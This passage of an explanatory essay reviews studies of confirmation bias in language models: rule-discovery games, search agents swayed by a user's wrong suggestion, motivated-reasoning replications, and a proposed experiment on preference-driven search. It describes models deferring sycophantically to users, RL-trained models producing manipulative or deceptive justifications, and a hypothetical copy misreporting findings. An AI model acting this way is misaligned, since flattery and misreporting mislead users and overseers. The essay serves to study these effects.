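In one example game from the paper, the starting numbers are 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have refuted it.

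Models that ran more contradicting tests tended to find the rule more often, but this may be because better models do both. The pattern was less regular within each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.85 in games it solved and 0.56 in games it didn't, whereas the two smaller Qwen3 models in thinking mode had slightly lower ratios in the games they solved. Thinking also improved success without making the tests less one-sided. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

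Jhaveri and colleagues also checked whether some models succeeded only because the hidden rules happened to be ones they tended to guess. They gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them all were equally likely. The link between contradicting tests and success remained but was modest (a correlation of 0.34).

### Prompts and training that changed the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had found to help people with Wason's task. The "Think-in-Opposites" instruction is to pick a feature of the example and test numbers that have the opposite feature. Under "Dual-Goal", the model has to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. A set that breaks the DAX rule is then an example of MED, so the model has a reason to test it.

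Among the thinking models, average success rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent with the first prompt and 57 per cent with the second. Among the non-thinking models, it rose from 19 per cent to 25 per cent with the first prompt but fell to 13 per cent with the second. The prompts also made the thinking models' tests less one-sided, although all six still ran more fitting tests than contradicting ones.

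Some of the improvement must have another cause. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50 to 59 per cent, but its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Most of the other models wrote more before each answer with this prompt, which may have helped by itself.

The researchers then tried to make the change permanent through distillation, which means training a model on outputs from another model or from itself under different instructions. They collected the tests that Qwen3 models proposed with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and trained models to propose the same tests without it. On new rules, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41 to 64 per cent after it was trained on its own prompted tests. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21 to 59 per cent after it was trained on the larger model's prompted tests. But Qwen3-8B also reached 44 per cent when trained on tests the larger model proposed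 without the prompt, with no clear change in its ratio, so it seems to have learned more than to propose tests that could contradict its hypotheses.

The training carried over to another puzzle, in which a model has to work out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B's success rate on this puzzle rose from 57 to 77 per cent, while Qwen3-8B hardly improved. When given up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60 per cent of one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 33 per cent for the original. The mathematics result is only loosely related to selecting evidence, because the model had already been told that its answer was wrong.

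### A user who suggests the wrong name

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small fictional worlds, so that no model could know the answers from its training. In one world, the model had to find out who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents from the time named the true author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later ones named Maren Corvane. Each keyword search showed the model up to three titles with short extracts, and it could open documents one at a time. It was allowed eight searches and openings in total.

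In one condition, the model received only the question. In the other, the user added that he believed the answer was Corvane but wasn't sure, and asked the model to check. The documents and search tool were the same, and each model received 200 such questions in both conditions.

The headline figure is how much accuracy a model loses when the user suggests the wrong name. Claude Opus 5 lost none and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points. This figure does not measure how a model searches. A model can answer wrongly because its searches never return the documents that name the true author, because it doesn't open them, or because it opens them and still chooses the name the user suggested. Xiao and Yu therefore recorded each stage separately. The table gives their results in percentage points, and a minus sign in the first three columns means the suggestion had the opposite effect.

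| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in finding opposing evidence | Drop in opening it | Change in accuracy when told to seek it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 |
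| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison.

For the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, the problem began with their searches. Luna's searches returned at least one document naming the true author for 76 per cent of the questions without a suggestion, but for only 21 per cent with the wrong suggestion. Sol opened such a document in 66 of its trials with the wrong suggestion, and never adopted the name the user had suggested in those trials. Qwen3-Next found the opposing documents nearly as often with the wrong suggestion as without one, but opened them for 26 per cent of the questions instead of 58.

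Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened the opposing evidence about as often as before but became less accurate. Their drop in accuracy looks like the result of biased evaluation or deference to the user. MiniMax M2.5 opened somewhat less of the opposing evidence, but it also adopted the suggested name in 45 per cent of the trials in which it had opened a document against that name.

Opus 5's result was near zero even though the suggestion changed its searches. The suggested name appeared in 29 per cent of them, up from 16 per cent, but Opus 5 still found the opposing documents. In a separate experiment with only three searches and openings, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results. Opus 5 adopted the wrong name about 26 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first. It never adopted the wrong name in the 58 trials where it had opened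 the document supporting the right one, but it did so in roughly 40 per cent of the other 142. When the models instead received all the documents in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

### Telling a model to look for counter-evidence

For six of the models, Xiao and Yu added an instruction either to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate.

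The instruction to seek opposing evidence restored nearly all of the accuracy that Sol had lost and about two thirds of what Luna had lost. Both models also found and opened more of the opposing documents. The instruction to read both sides helped them about half as much and barely helped Qwen3-Next.

GLM-5 gained 30 points when it was instructed to seek opposing evidence, although it was already opening that evidence nearly as often as it could. The instruction may have changed how it weighed the documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents under the same instruction but became less accurate. More balanced reading does not help a model that draws the wrong conclusion from what it reads. Xiao and Yu treat these trials as exploratory.

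### A planted hypothesis is not a desire

None of the models had anything to gain from a particular rule or author. In Wason's task, they behaved like the driver who checks only the fuel pump because that is the cause she thought of.

The user's suggestion could influence a search in several ways even if the model has no preference for the suggested answer. The simplest is that the model copies the suggested name into its query. The name appeared in 14 per cent of Luna's searches without the suggestion and 79 per cent with it. A keyword search for "Corvane" returns documents about Corvane, much as a search for "coffee health risks" returns pages about risks. Xiao and Yu accept that they cannot separate copying from a preference for supporting evidence.

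A model may also trust the user. When the user suggested the correct name, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. Luna therefore seems to follow suggestions whether they are right or wrong. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, only GLM-5's accuracy clearly changed, and it improved. A tendency to protect one's own beliefs should have lowered accuracy here, though a guess about a fictional author hardly counts as a belief.

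Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. If training has rewarded a model for agreeing with people, it may have something like a preference for the user to be right. Its searches would then be motivated, but the experiment can't show this, because the model could also be copying the name the user suggested or treating the suggestion as trustworthy.

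People who have put work into a plan often want it to have been worthwhile, and another of Xiao and Yu's experiments comes closer to testing for such a motive in models. The researchers gave models a record of ten unproductive search steps, then let them continue. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 23.5 per cent of trials, compared with 87 per cent after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models showed smaller drops.

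To test whether the models were defending their own work, the researchers described identical work either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's. They found no detectable difference in how long any model persisted. The fruitless searches themselves seem to have kept the models on the wrong path, although telling a model that the work is its own may not give it any stake in that work.

### Evidence that the models did not choose

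When researchers give a model the evidence, they can test whether a motive changes how the model weighs it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation, which gave them a directional goal, and others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them an accuracy goal. People with the directional goal moved closer to their party's position.

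The models did not reproduce the human results. Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions of each study by average opinion and compared each model's ranking with the human one. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best match was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the study of the energy law, and most were much weaker. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons.

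This is weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. A model without a party has no affiliation to defend, so the instruction may have had no partisan motive to affect. In one of the studies, the researchers also gave some models personal characteristics, and the models' results still did not match people's. But the models' opinions followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions did, so inconsistent answers could have hidden a small effect.

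Reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce justifications that favour the behaviour it was trained in. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports this effect and calls it motivated reasoning, after Kunda, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also reports it. This is biased evaluation rather than selective data acquisition.

### A test for desire-driven search

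An experimenter testing whether a preference can affect what a model searches for has to keep the hypothesis fixed and change only what the model stands to gain. Rewarding one copy of a model for reporting that code works and another for finding bugs also changes which statements are rewarded, so the first copy may skip the tests simply because it gets no reward for running them.

The factory game avoided this problem by paying people for being in a certain kind of factory, regardless of their answers. Developers cannot train a preference into a model in quite the same way, because reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to more reward, and this reward would be the same whatever the model did. They would have to create the preference first and then test it on a different task.

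Suppose researchers train one copy of a model, on unrelated tasks, to help a firm called Alder succeed, and another copy to help its competitor, Birch. They then ask both copies whether Alder's new brake is safe, suggest to both that it is, and reward both only for a correct answer. If the Alder copy opens accident reports in 60 per cent of trials and the Birch copy in 75 per cent, the suggestion cannot explain the difference, because both copies received it. Repeating the test with the suggestion that the brake is unsafe would show how much the suggestion alone affects how often each copy opens the reports.

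Several checks would be necessary.

1. Both copies should estimate the brake's safety before they search. The Alder copy's training may have taught it to expect good products from Alder, in which case its search could follow an expectation and not a preference.
2. The accident reports should have neutral titles, so that copying words from the question does not favour either side.
3. Both copies should also judge a complete set of reports that somebody else has chosen. If they disagree about these, at least some of the bias lies in evaluation.
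4. Each copy should forecast the results of a later crash test, with a reward for accuracy. A copy that calls the brake safe but forecasts a failure is misreporting what it has found.

An easier version would describe the stakes in the prompt. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that such descriptions can affect a model's choices. They offered five models a choice between two tasks and added a sentence to one of the tasks. A promised reward of $1,000 or a threatened punishment made the models more likely to choose that task, and a sentence calling the effort pointless made them avoid it. But the reward was for completing the task successfully, so it favoured no particular conclusion, and the experiment did not measure how the models looked for evidence.

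An experimenter could adapt this by promising the model $1,000 if the brake turns out to be safe, whatever it answers. The promise would easily produce a one-sided search, but the result would be hard to interpret because the model might only be imitating hopeful people. Training the preference on unrelated tasks reduces this problem, because the question about the brake then doesn't have to mention any stakes.

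The Alder copy would also help to distinguish Byrnes's account from a simpler one, in which a model that wants Alder to succeed looks for whatever information is most useful to the firm. Such a model would have good reason to look for faults in the brake, because a recall would hurt Alder. It should therefore open at least as many accident reports as the Birch copy. If Byrnes is right, the Alder copy will open fewer, or stop sooner once the early ones are reassuring.
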